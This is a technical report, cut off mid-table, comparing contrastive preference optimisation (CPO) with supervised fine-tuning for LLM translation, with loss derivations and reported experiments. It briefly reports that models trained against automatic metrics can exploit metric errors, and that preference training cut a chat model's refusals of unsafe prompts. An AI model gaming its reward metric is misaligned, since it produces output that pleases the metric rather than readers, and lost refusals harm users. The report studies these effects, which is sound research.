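# Contrastive preference objectives versus supervised fine-tuning on preferred outputs: what the rejected option adds and what it costs

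## What are the two training methods being compared?

Preference tuning is a late stage in building a language model. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust it towards outputs that a person or a scoring program has judged good. The data for this adjustment often consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains one input, two outputs for it, and a judgment of which is better. The better one is called the chosen output and the worse one the rejected output.

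A developer can use such a pair in two ways. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chosen outputs, which trains the model to imitate the chosen output and discards the rejected one. The alternative, used by Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), also trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities it gives the two outputs. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues proposed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (January 2024), and researchers have compared the two methods most directly in that field. Other methods share the initials, but "CPO" here always means theirs.

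The choice of method matters because training on the rejected output seems to have a drawback. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, found that CPO usually improves the score used to choose the pairs more than SFT does, but can lower other scores that SFT leaves intact. The rest of this report depends on whether that drop comes from the training objective, the outputs used in the pairs, or both.

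### The losses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. These products get tiny very fast, so practitioners take logarithms and add them up instead:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

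Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the output. Adding a token cannot raise it, so long outputs tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones.

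Training means changing $\theta$ to make some quantity, the loss, smaller. For SFT on chosen outputs the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. Making this smaller makes the chosen outputs more probable. The rejected output $y_r$ appears nowhere in it.

CPO keeps that loss whole and adds a second part in front:

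$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]\Big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

The preference term is new, while the likelihood term is exactly the earlier objective, SFT on chosen outputs. The difference in the inner brackets is the margin, which measures how much more likely the chosen output is than the rejected one under the model. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the margin, and the logistic function $\sigma$ then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

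Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, as did Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. With that value, the preference term is 0.69 at a margin of zero and 1.31 at a margin of −10. At a margin of 10, the model assigns the chosen output about 22,000 times the probability of the rejected one, yet the term is still 0.31. It can therefore keep falling long after the model ranks the two outputs correctly.

CPO descends from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a short cut. The usual procedure at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback: fit a separate reward model to people's preferences, then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss on preference pairs could stand in for both steps:

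$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO also uses a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. DPO therefore trains the model to make the chosen output more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was when training began, whatever the initial gap. The $\beta$ in this loss comes from the reinforcement-learning problem, where it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes the reference model as implicitly building that constraint into the loss.

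CPO does not use a frozen copy of the model, which saves memory and time. Xu and colleagues justify removing the copy with a mathematical bound, and they rely on the likelihood term to keep the model near the chosen outputs. The original DPO has no likelihood term. If CPO and SFT on chosen outputs give different results on the same pairs, only the preference term in the loss can explain the difference.

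### The metrics

Professional translators are expensive, so this work nearly always uses an automatic score to decide which output in a pair is better. A score used this way is called the alignment metric. The trained model is then evaluated with similar scores, sometimes the same ones.

Lexical metrics measure a translation's overlap with a human reference, the human-written translation supplied with the dataset. Neural metrics are models trained on human ratings of translation quality, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues note that they agree with human judgement much better than lexical metrics do. A reference-based metric needs the human reference, while a reference-free metric (also called quality estimation) scores a translation from the source sentence alone. All lexical metrics here are reference-based, while neural metrics can be either.

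| Metric | Type | Needs a human reference? | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | lexical, overlap of words | yes | higher |
| chrF | lexical, overlap of characters | yes | higher |
| COMET-22 | neural | yes | higher |
| CometKiwi | neural | no | higher |
| xCOMET | neural | works with or without | higher |
| MetricX | neural | works with or without | lower |

Unlike the other metrics, MetricX runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), as the Google Translate Research Team explains in its *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). The team used MetricX without references by leaving the reference field empty.

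The same point difference can mean different things on different metrics. Xu and colleagues use thresholds from Kocmi and colleagues (2024), which estimate how large a gap between two systems must be before human judges would agree on the winner 80% of the time. The threshold is 1.24 points for xCOMET and the largest version of CometKiwi, 0.56 for COMET-22, and 2.34 for BLEU. A two-point fall in BLEU is therefore weaker evidence of a drop in quality than a two-point fall in xCOMET.

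Both families have known faults. A lexical metric compares a translation with one particular wording, so it can penalise valid alternatives, as Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*. Xu and colleagues give an example from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The winning Czech-to-English system scored 64.14 BLEU against 46.86 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored higher on xCOMET without a reference, 88.48 to 85.65. They suspect that the winner had trained on text very close to the test set.

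Reference-free metrics have a different weakness. They are only models of human judgement, so a system trained against them can learn to exploit their mistakes. Han and colleagues had to add a language check to their training because fluent text in the wrong language could otherwise score highly. When the two kinds of metric disagree, neither is conclusive.

### How Xu and colleagues built their pairs

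Most of the comparisons between CPO and SFT go back to one dataset. To build it, Xu and colleagues started with FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with professional translations in many languages. They took 2,009 sentences for each of five languages (Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian) and used each in both directions, into and out of English, for a total of ten directions and about 20,000 inputs.

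For each input, they gathered a pool of three candidate translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4, and one from ALMA-13B-LoRA. ALMA-13B-LoRA is a translation model with 13 billion parameters that an earlier project had built from Meta's LLaMA-2, and it was also the base model they went on to train. A pool that draws on several sources like this is a multi-system pool. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues later compared it with a single-system pool of 50 translations per sentence, all sampled from the base model.

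Xu and colleagues give an example of the candidate translations for one Chinese sentence. The sentence says that Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council for the fifth time in four years, and it gives the council's abbreviation, CEP, in brackets. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." ALMA and GPT-4 both spelled out the council's name, and GPT-4 also kept the mention of Haiti.

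Xu and colleagues then scored every candidate with two reference-free metrics, xCOMET and the largest CometKiwi, and averaged the two scores. They used the translation with the highest average as the chosen output and the one with the lowest as the rejected output, and dropped the one in between. If GPT-4's version of the Martelly sentence scored highest and the reference scored lowest, those two would form the pair, and ALMA's version would not be used in training.

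Any of the three sources can supply either the preferred or the rejected translation. Xu and colleagues found that the human reference supplied only 17% of the preferred translations for German and 27% for Czech, with the other languages in between. GPT-4 and ALMA supplied the rest in fairly even shares. The rejected translation is often decent too. This was deliberate, because they wanted to teach the model to avoid small flaws, and examples with gross errors would not have taught it that.

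Xu and colleagues also added a small set of pairs judged by human evaluators, who compared Google Translate's and GPT-4's translations of about a thousand English sentences into each of German and Chinese. The evaluators called roughly a quarter of the comparisons ties. Xu and colleagues report that adding these pairs made little difference. Training took a single pass over the data and updated 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. They named the resulting model ALMA-R.

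### Why add the rejected output?

Xu and colleagues made two criticisms of ordinary fine-tuning on human references. The first is that a model trained to imitate the references is limited by their quality, which is lower than people assume. To show this, they scored the FLORES-200 references and the translations by ALMA and GPT-4 with the same two metrics they used for the pairs. The percentages give the share of sentences on which a model's translation outscored the reference.

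| Translation | CometKiwi | Beats reference | xCOMET | Beats reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English: reference | 85.31 | – | 88.82 | – |
| Into English: ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| Into English: GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| Out of English: reference | 87.85 | – | 94.42 | – |
| Out of English: ALMA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| Out of English: GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

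The models clearly score higher than the references for translation into English. The references have the higher average on both metrics for translation out of English, although ALMA scores higher on CometKiwi in 42% of cases. The complaint about references is therefore much better supported for translation into English.

How FLORES-200 was built probably explains part of that difference. Translators started with English text and translated it into the other languages. When translating into English, the "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and the input is a translation of it. A metric that compares an output only with its input will give the original a lower score wherever the translator changed something.

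The Martelly sentence looks like such a case. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and "Martelly's fifth CEP" most likely means the fifth council formed under him, but in the Chinese version he isselected for the council himself. Both models translated the Chinese faithfully, and the reference seems deficient mainly because the Chinese had already departed from its meaning. Not every reference can be defended this way, but the 73% is weaker evidence of bad human translation than it first appears.

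Poor references are a reason to choose a better target, which SFT on chosen outputs already does. The argument for CPO in particular rests on Xu and colleagues' other complaint, that imitation never shows the model what to avoid. Strong systems make small errors, such as leaving out part of a sentence, and a model trained only on good examples gets no explicit signal about them. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the chosen output's probability in SFT does lower the total for all the alternatives, but SFT can't direct that reduction at a particular near miss, as CPO's preference term does. Only experiments can show whether this improves translations.

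### Where the two methods stand in 2026

The main experiments in this comparison date from 2024 and use a base model that is now old. Post-training for translation has changed since then, but unevenly.

Training models to imitate selected outputs is still standard. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google team drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept the best by MetricX score, and fine-tuned on those together with human translations. This is effectively SFT on chosen outputs. In *Index-Translate*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise fine-tune on translations that they regenerated with frontier models and filtered for quality.

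The stage after imitation has changed more. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) kept a preference-optimisation stage and added reinforcement learning after it. The 2026 releases rely on reinforcement learning directly, mostly through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model being trained generates several translations of the same sentence, a reward function scores them, and the update favours those above the group's average over those below it. Han and colleagues sample eight translations at a time and use the average of xCOMET and CometKiwi, the two metrics used to rank the ALMA-R data, as the reward. *Hy-MT2* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) instead uses a language model as the judge and combines GRPO with distillation, in which a model learns from the output probabilities of stronger teachers.

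The older comparison is still relevant. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) compares SFT on the best translations with DPO-type losses and GRPO. Like CPO, GRPO pushes the model away from weaker outputs, but it samples them fresh from the model itself, while CPO uses a fixed set partly generated by other systems.

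## How does the rejected option change what the model learns?

In CPO, the rejected output affects training only through the preference term. Xu and colleagues obtained that term by removing the reference model from DPO, then added the likelihood term as a partial substitute for that model.

### From DPO to CPO

DPO's frozen copy of the model roughly doubles the memory and time that training needs. Rearranging the loss shows where the copy comes in:

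$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d - d_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the margin under the model in training, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin under the frozen copy. Xu and colleagues replaced the copy with a uniform reference model, which gives every possible output the same probability. Its $d_{\text{ref}}$ is always zero, so it drops out of the formula and nobody has to store or run it. What remains is CPO's preference term:

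$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta d)\big]$$

"Uniform" has to mean uniform over whole outputs. If a model instead picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, each extra token would lower the output's log-probability by 10.4, so the log-probabilities of two outputs of different lengths would not cancel. Because they do cancel when whole outputs are equally likely, CPO has no correction for length. If the rejected output is longer than the chosen one, the margin tends to start positive for that reason alone.

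Removing the copy also removes the anchor that kept the model near its starting point. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a constraint: while lowering the preference term, the model must stay close to an ideal model $\pi^*$ that produces outputs like the chosen ones. They call this a behaviour-cloning regulariser, behaviour cloning being another name for training by imitation. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

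$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log \pi^*(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first sum does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The other sum is the average log-probability that the model being trained assigns to the ideal model's outputs. The ideal model is unavailable, but the chosen outputs can replace samples from it. The part of the divergence that training can change is then $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)]$, the likelihood term.

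The last step turns the constraint into a penalty, which is multiplied by a weight and added to the loss. Xu and colleagues set the weight to 1, but the derivation allows any positive value. Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used implementation, *CPO Trainer*, lists the weight as an adjustable setting that defaults to 1.

Unlike the old anchor, the likelihood term pulls the model towards the chosen outputs, whoever wrote them. If GPT-4 wrote the chosen translation, the term moves the model away from its old behaviour.

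### Does the theorem justify removing the reference model?

Xu and colleagues support the uniform reference model with a theorem that if DPO used the ideal model as its reference, the DPO loss plus a constant would be at most CPO's preference term. Lowering the preference term would then lower an upper bound on the DPO loss.

Their proof assumes that the ideal model gives the chosen output a probability of exactly 1. Write $q$ for $\pi^*(y_r \mid x)^\beta$, the ideal model's probability for the rejected output raised to the power $\beta$. For a single pair, the DPO loss is then

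$$\log\!\big(q + e^{-\beta d}\big) - \log q$$

Adding the constant $\log q$ gives $\log(q + e^{-\beta d})$. Since $q$ is at most 1, this is at most $\log(1 + e^{-\beta d})$, which equals the preference term.

The proof assumes that an ideal model gives the chosen output a probability of 1. Probabilities sum to 1, so the model must give every other output, including the rejected one, a probability of 0. Then $q$ is 0, $\log q$ is minus infinity and the DPO loss is infinite. The theorem adds $\log q$ to the DPO loss, so the result is undefined. The proof allows the rejected output's probability to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which is incompatible with its assumption about the chosen output.

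The argument holds if we instead make the weaker assumption that the ideal model gives both outputs nonzero probability, and the chosen one at least as much as the rejected one. This is also more realistic, because most sentences have several acceptable translations. If $q$ now stands for the ratio $\pi^*(y_r \mid x)/\pi^*(y_c \mid x)$ raised to the power $\beta$, it lies between 0 and 1, the constant is finite, and the same steps apply. The derivation of the likelihood term also remains valid, because it doesn't depend on the chosen output having a probability of 1.

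Even the repaired theorem proves little about how well CPO will work. An upper bound is informative only if it is close to the quantity it bounds, and here the gap can widen as training succeeds. When $q$ is very small, the gap grows from about 0.7 at a margin of zero to 2.1 at a margin of 20. The theorem also concerns a version of DPO that nobody can run, because it needs the ideal model, which is unavailable.

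So the theorem is best read as a motivation for the loss, and the case for CPO has to come from experiments. Xu and colleagues found that the model translated worse when they retrained it with either term of the loss alone than with both together.

### How hard does each term push?

Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, so for one pair the CPO step points along

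$$(1 + w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \;-\; w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x), \qquad w = \beta\big(1 - \sigma(\beta d)\big)$$

Setting $w$ to 0 in this expression gives SFT on chosen outputs. The rejected output therefore adds a push of weight $w$ away from itself and strengthens the pull towards the chosen output by the same weight.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, $w$ cannot exceed 0.1. It is 0.05 when the two outputs are equally likely. It falls to 0.012 at a margin of 20, where the chosen output is more likely, and rises to 0.088 at a margin of −20, where the rejected one is more likely. For two 30-token outputs, a margin of 20 only requires the chosen tokens to be about twice as likely as the rejected ones on average.

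CPO therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. DPO does too, but its ranking is relative to a frozen copy of the model. The model and the copy are identical at the start of training, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.05, whatever its margin. CPO's weights are unequal from the first step, so it matters which system produced each output, since a model usually gives its own outputs higher probabilities than those of other systems.

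At a margin of zero, CPO pulls the model towards the chosen output with a weight of 1.05 and pushes it away from the rejected one with a weight of only 0.05, so it looks like SFT with a small correction.

The effect of each weight also depends on the gradient it multiplies, and these gradients can differ greatly in size. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising or lowering the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ changes that token's own score in proportion to $1 - p$, so a token that is already near certain produces almost no gradient. For example, if a chosen token has a probability of 0.95 and a rejected token has a probability of 0.10, the chosen token's score rises in proportion to 1.05 × 0.05, or about 0.053, and the rejected token's score falls in proportion to 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045. The two changes are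 nearly equal, even though the weights differ by a factor of 21.

Xu and colleagues started from a model that already translated well, so it probably gave many tokens in the preferred translations a probability close to 1. The preference term could therefore matter more than its weight suggests.

### Does the likelihood term sum over tokens or average?

The weights above assume that both terms sum the log-probabilities of all tokens in an output, as the paper's formula implies. Software often averages the likelihood term over tokens instead, so that long outputs do not dominate training. If CPO's software averaged the likelihood term but summed the preference term, the balance between the two would change greatly.

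Hugging Face added CPO to TRL, its library for this kind of training, in March 2024, according to a copy of the ALMA project's page on Ecosyste.ms. The documentation notes that DPO's loss sums over the output, and CPO's default preference loss takes its form from DPO. It describes the likelihood term only as a "mean", which could be over tokens or over outputs. Neither TRL nor the released ALMA code has been confirmed to average this term over tokens, so the last two columns below hold only if they do.

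For a 30-token chosen output, averaging over its tokens would cut the likelihood term's weight from 1 to 1/30. Each ratio is the pull towards the chosen output divided by the push away from the rejected one.

| Margin | Push on rejected | Pull on chosen, summed | Ratio | Pull on chosen, averaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 1.088 | 12 | 0.121 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 1.050 | 21 | 0.083 | 1.7 |
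| 20 | 0.012 | 1.012 | 85 | 0.045 | 3.8 |

With summing, the preference term is a minor adjustment to SFT, at least by weight. With averaging, it supplies more than half of the pull towards the chosen output at a margin of zero, and the push away from the rejected output is no longer minor. An experiment that compares "CPO" with SFT could be testing either version.

### What does SFT on chosen outputs leave open?

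SFT can raise the probability of a rejected output along with that of the chosen one. This happens easily when the two share most of their words.

Suppose the chosen translation is "She arrived on Monday evening" and the rejected one is "She arrived on Monday", the kind of omission Xu and colleagues wanted to prevent. Before training, the model gives the shared opening a probability of 0.5. After that opening, it continues with "evening" with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.3. If we ignore the small chance that it adds more words after "evening", the chosen output has a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.15.

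Now suppose SFT raises the probability of the opening to 0.8 and of "evening" to 0.65, while the probability of stopping falls slightly to 0.28. The probability of the chosen output rises to 0.52, but that of the rejected output also rises, to 0.22. The model has become somewhat better at the point where the two translations diverge, but it is also more likely to produce the omission because it reaches that point more often.

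In the preference term, however, the shared opening of such a pair adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancels out of the margin. The term therefore directly trains only the choice between "evening" and stopping. ALMA and GPT-4 both began their translations of the Martelly sentence with "This is". If those two translations formed a pair, the preference term would directly train only the choices from the third word onwards.

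SFT spreads its effort over every token of the chosen output, so this focus is the strongest theoretical reason to use the rejected one.

### What does a preference pair leave open?

Training on pairs also leaves the probability of each output undetermined, because the margin is the logarithm of a ratio and very different probabilities can give the same ratio. If a model could produce only three outputs (a chosen one, a rejected one and a third outside the pair), training could lead to either of the results below.

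| | Chosen | Rejected | Third output | Preference term | Likelihood term | CPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Result A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Result B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.61 | 2.24 |

The chosen output is four times as likely as the rejected one in both results, so the preference term has the same value. But in result B the chosen output has lost half its probability, and the model usually produces the third output. Whether that is harmful depends on what the third output is, and the pair contains no information about it.

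DPO's reference model does not help separate the results here. The frozen copy gives the chosen and rejected outputs equal probabilities, so $d_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and DPO has the same loss as CPO's preference term in every row. CPO's likelihood term does separate the results, because it raises the total loss for result B above its value at the starting point.

A contrastive preference objective can lower the probability of the chosen output, because a language model computes all of its scores from shared parameters. An update that lowers the rejected output's score can also lower the chosen output's score and raise that of some third output. If training could adjust each score independently, the preference term would raise the chosen output's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the third unchanged, so the chosen output's probability would rise.

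### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several groups had noticed that chosen outputs often lost probability during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen outputs.

Developers can watch for displacement. Hugging Face's trainer records the average log-probability of the chosen outputs and the average margin, each multiplied by $\beta$. If the margin rises while the log-probability of the chosen outputs falls, displacement is occurring.

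Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability lost by the chosen output goes to outputs that are about as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as outputs with the opposite meaning.

They first looked for it in a very simple setting, using statements from the Persona dataset, to which a model replies with a single token indicating whether it agrees. They trained three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, first with one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then with DPO on a single statement with one chosen and one rejected token. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different statements.

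| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
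| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "Sure" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability shifted towards variants that differ only in capitalisation or a preceding space, which is harmless. When the tokens had similar meanings, as with "No" and "Never", probability often shifted to the opposite answer, so training a model to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made it more likely to agree.

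Earlier explanations attributed displacement to long outputs, large numbers of competing examples, limited model capacity or the preceding SFT stage. These experiments used one example and one-token outputs, and Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped SFT or replaced DPO with a related loss. Displacement can therefore occur without those factors, though they may still make it worse.

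#### Why similar outputs cause it

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a model scores tokens. The model summarises the text so far in a long list of numbers called the hidden embedding. It also stores a list of the same length, called an unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

The preference term moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. As a made-up example, suppose a single entry broadly tracks agreement, with a value of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and everything else stays fixed. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−2) = 1, towards agreement. After a step of that size, the score of "Never" falls by 2, the score of "No" falls by 1, and the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

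If the preferred answer "No", the rejected answer "Never" and the opposite answer "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end with 0.68, 0.03 and 0.29. The preference loss has improved because "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But "No" has become less likely than it was, and "Yes" is nearly six times as likely as before. Subtracting "Never" from "No" largely cancels what they have in common and leaves a difference in strength, which in this case points towards "Yes".

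For outputs of more than one token, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \langle S_c, S_r\rangle - \lVert S_c\rVert^2$$

$S_c$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings across the chosen output, and $S_r$ is the same sum for the rejected output. The angle brackets denote the entry-by-entry multiplication and addition described above, and $\lVert S_c\rVert^2$ is that operation applied to $S_c$ and itself. A higher score means that the model represents the two outputs more similarly and that the chosen one is predicted to fall more.

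The theory behind the CHES score assumes, as a simplification, that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, although all of them depend on the same network. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the score on two ordinary preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. The score correctly identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

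#### The refusal experiment

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability away from the preferred refusals and towards answers that complied. They prevented the drop by removing the pairs with high CHES scores and training again.

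### How far does the likelihood term protect against displacement?

These results do not transfer directly to CPO because it has a likelihood term. The gradient weights roughly indicate how much that term helps.

In a small training step on one pair, the pull towards the chosen output raises its log-probability, but the push away from the rejected output may lower it because the two outputs share parameters. Let $k$ be the ratio of that decrease to that increase when the pull and the push have equal weights. The preference term alone weights them equally, so the chosen output loses probability whenever $k$ is greater than 1. The CHES score has the same form, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and is positive when $\langle S_c, S_r\rangle$ is greater than $\lVert S_c\rVert^2$.

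In CPO, displacement would require $k$ to exceed the ratio of pull to push. At a margin of zero, that ratio is 21 if the likelihood term sums over tokens, so that pair is unlikely to cause displacement. If the term averages over 30 tokens, the ratio is 1.7, and the term gives little protection.

The loss also limits how far displacement can go over a whole training run. The preference term is never negative, so if the CPO loss on a pair ends lower than it started, the likelihood term can have risen by at most the preference term's starting value. That value is 0.69 for a pair that starts at a margin of zero. If the likelihood term is summed over tokens, the chosen output's probability can therefore fall by half at most. If it is averaged over 30 tokens, the probability of each token can halve on average, which lowers the whole output's probability by a factor of about a billion. These are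 worst cases rather than predictions, but the limit depends heavily on whether the implementation sums or averages, which the formula does not specify.

Razin and colleagues' analysis shows how adding an SFT term, as CPO and several other losses do, reduces displacement. In their refusal experiments, however, adding such a term prevented the harm less effectively than removing the pairs whose two outputs were most similar. The term pushes up the probability of the chosen output but doesn't remove the conflict between the two outputs.

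In the abstract of their 2025 paper on AlphaPO, Gupta and colleagues report that displacement often affects both DPO and a popular successor, SimPO. AlphaPO tries to control it by changing the shape of the loss.

For translation, Xu and colleagues deliberately used rejected outputs that were nearly as good as the chosen ones. This may conflict with the advice of Razin and colleagues, who recommend pairs whose outputs the model represents as clearly distinct. The model seems likely to represent two competent translations of one sentence similarly, although confirming this would require the CHES scores of actual translation pairs.

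Displacement might also be less harmful in translation than in the refusal experiment, where refusing and complying were clearly distinct. A sentence can have dozens of good translations, so probability that leaves the chosen one may move to another that is just as good. Lexical metrics could still fall, but only because the wording had changed. If the probability moved to translations with additions or omissions instead, the fall would reflect a loss of quality.

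## Does the rejected option raise the score being optimised?

Two studies from 2024 compared CPO with SFT on chosen outputs, training both on the same pairs. In both studies, CPO had a higher average on the alignment metric, by about a third of a point to more than three points, depending on the metric and on whether the model was translating into or out of English.

### The original comparison

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ALMA-13B-LoRA separately with SFT, DPO, CPO and a fourth loss that adds the likelihood term to DPO. They tested all four models on sentences from the 2022 WMT competition (2021 for Icelandic), and these are the averages over five languages.

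| Direction | Metric | Base | SFT | DPO | DPO + likelihood term | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | CometKiwi | 81.50 | 81.99 | 81.36 | 82.42 | 82.43 |
| Into English | xCOMET | 86.74 | 88.40 | 86.58 | 89.05 | 89.11 |
| Out of English | CometKiwi | 82.66 | 82.42 | 82.07 | 84.74 | 85.74 |
| Out of English | xCOMET | 92.76 | 92.54 | 92.25 | 93.53 | 94.05 |

A large part of CPO's gain in translation into English comes from having better translations to imitate. SFT gains 0.49 points on CometKiwi, compared with 0.93 for CPO, and 1.66 points on xCOMET, compared with 2.37 for CPO. For German, the two methods score almost the same on CometKiwi, with 83.98 for SFT and 83.97 for CPO.

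In translation from English, SFT slightly lowers both scores, while CPO raises CometKiwi by 3.08 points. CPO scores higher than SFT for every target language, with gaps ranging from 2.4 points (German) to 3.8 points (Chinese).

The quality of the references may explain why imitation helps in only one direction. The FLORES-200 references scored well below the machine translations only for translation into English, so replacing them gave the model much better targets in that direction. Out of English, the model had less to learn from SFT, and ALMA had already been trained on some of the references before this experiment.

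Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter version of ALMA and found the same pattern. For translation out of English, the CometKiwi score was 80.80 for the base model, 80.38 after SFT, 80.01 after DPO and 83.34 after CPO. For translation into English, the scores in the same order were 80.50, 81.06, 80.35 and 81.39.

When translating out of English, the 13-billion-parameter CPO model outscored GPT-4 on CometKiwi, 85.74 to 83.83, although GPT-4 had written many of the model's training translations. This is possible in principle because the chosen output is the best of three candidates, and so scores higher on average than the output of any single source. But CPO could also have outscored GPT-4 by learning features that raise the metric's score but don't matter to readers, and automatic scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

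### Why did DPO fail?

DPO lowered all four averages in the table. Adding the likelihood term made the out-of-English CometKiwi score rise by about two points instead of falling, which is good evidence that DPO failed here because it lacked that term.

But the likelihood term can't explain the gain by itself, since training on it alone is SFT, which lowered the out-of-English CometKiwi score by 0.24 compared with the base model. DPO alone lowered the score by 0.59, and combining the two raised it by 2.08. Xu and colleagues also found that CPO did worse with either term alone than with both.

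A likely reason is that each term limits the other's failure, since the likelihood term keeps the probability of the chosen output from falling and the preference term makes slightly worse outputs less likely. Confirming this in ALMA would require the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected translations during training.

Xu and colleagues trained DPO with the default $\beta$ of 0.1 and a single pass over the data, so better tuning might have improved its results.

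CPO also scored a full point higher on CometKiwi than DPO with the likelihood term when translating out of English, though the two scored the same into English. The losses differ only in that CPO drops the reference model, so dropping it did no harm in this experiment and may have helped. One possible reason, untested on these data, is that CPO, unlike DPO, concentrates on wrongly ranked pairs from the first step.

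### A second study with the same model

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reran the comparison with the original code, base model and training settings, but picked the pairs using one metric at a time, where Xu and colleagues had averaged two. Their test set had 17,471 sentences with references, covering the same ten directions. The scores below are for the metric used to pick the pairs.

| Alignment metric | Direction | Base | SFT | CPO |
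|---|---|---|---|---|
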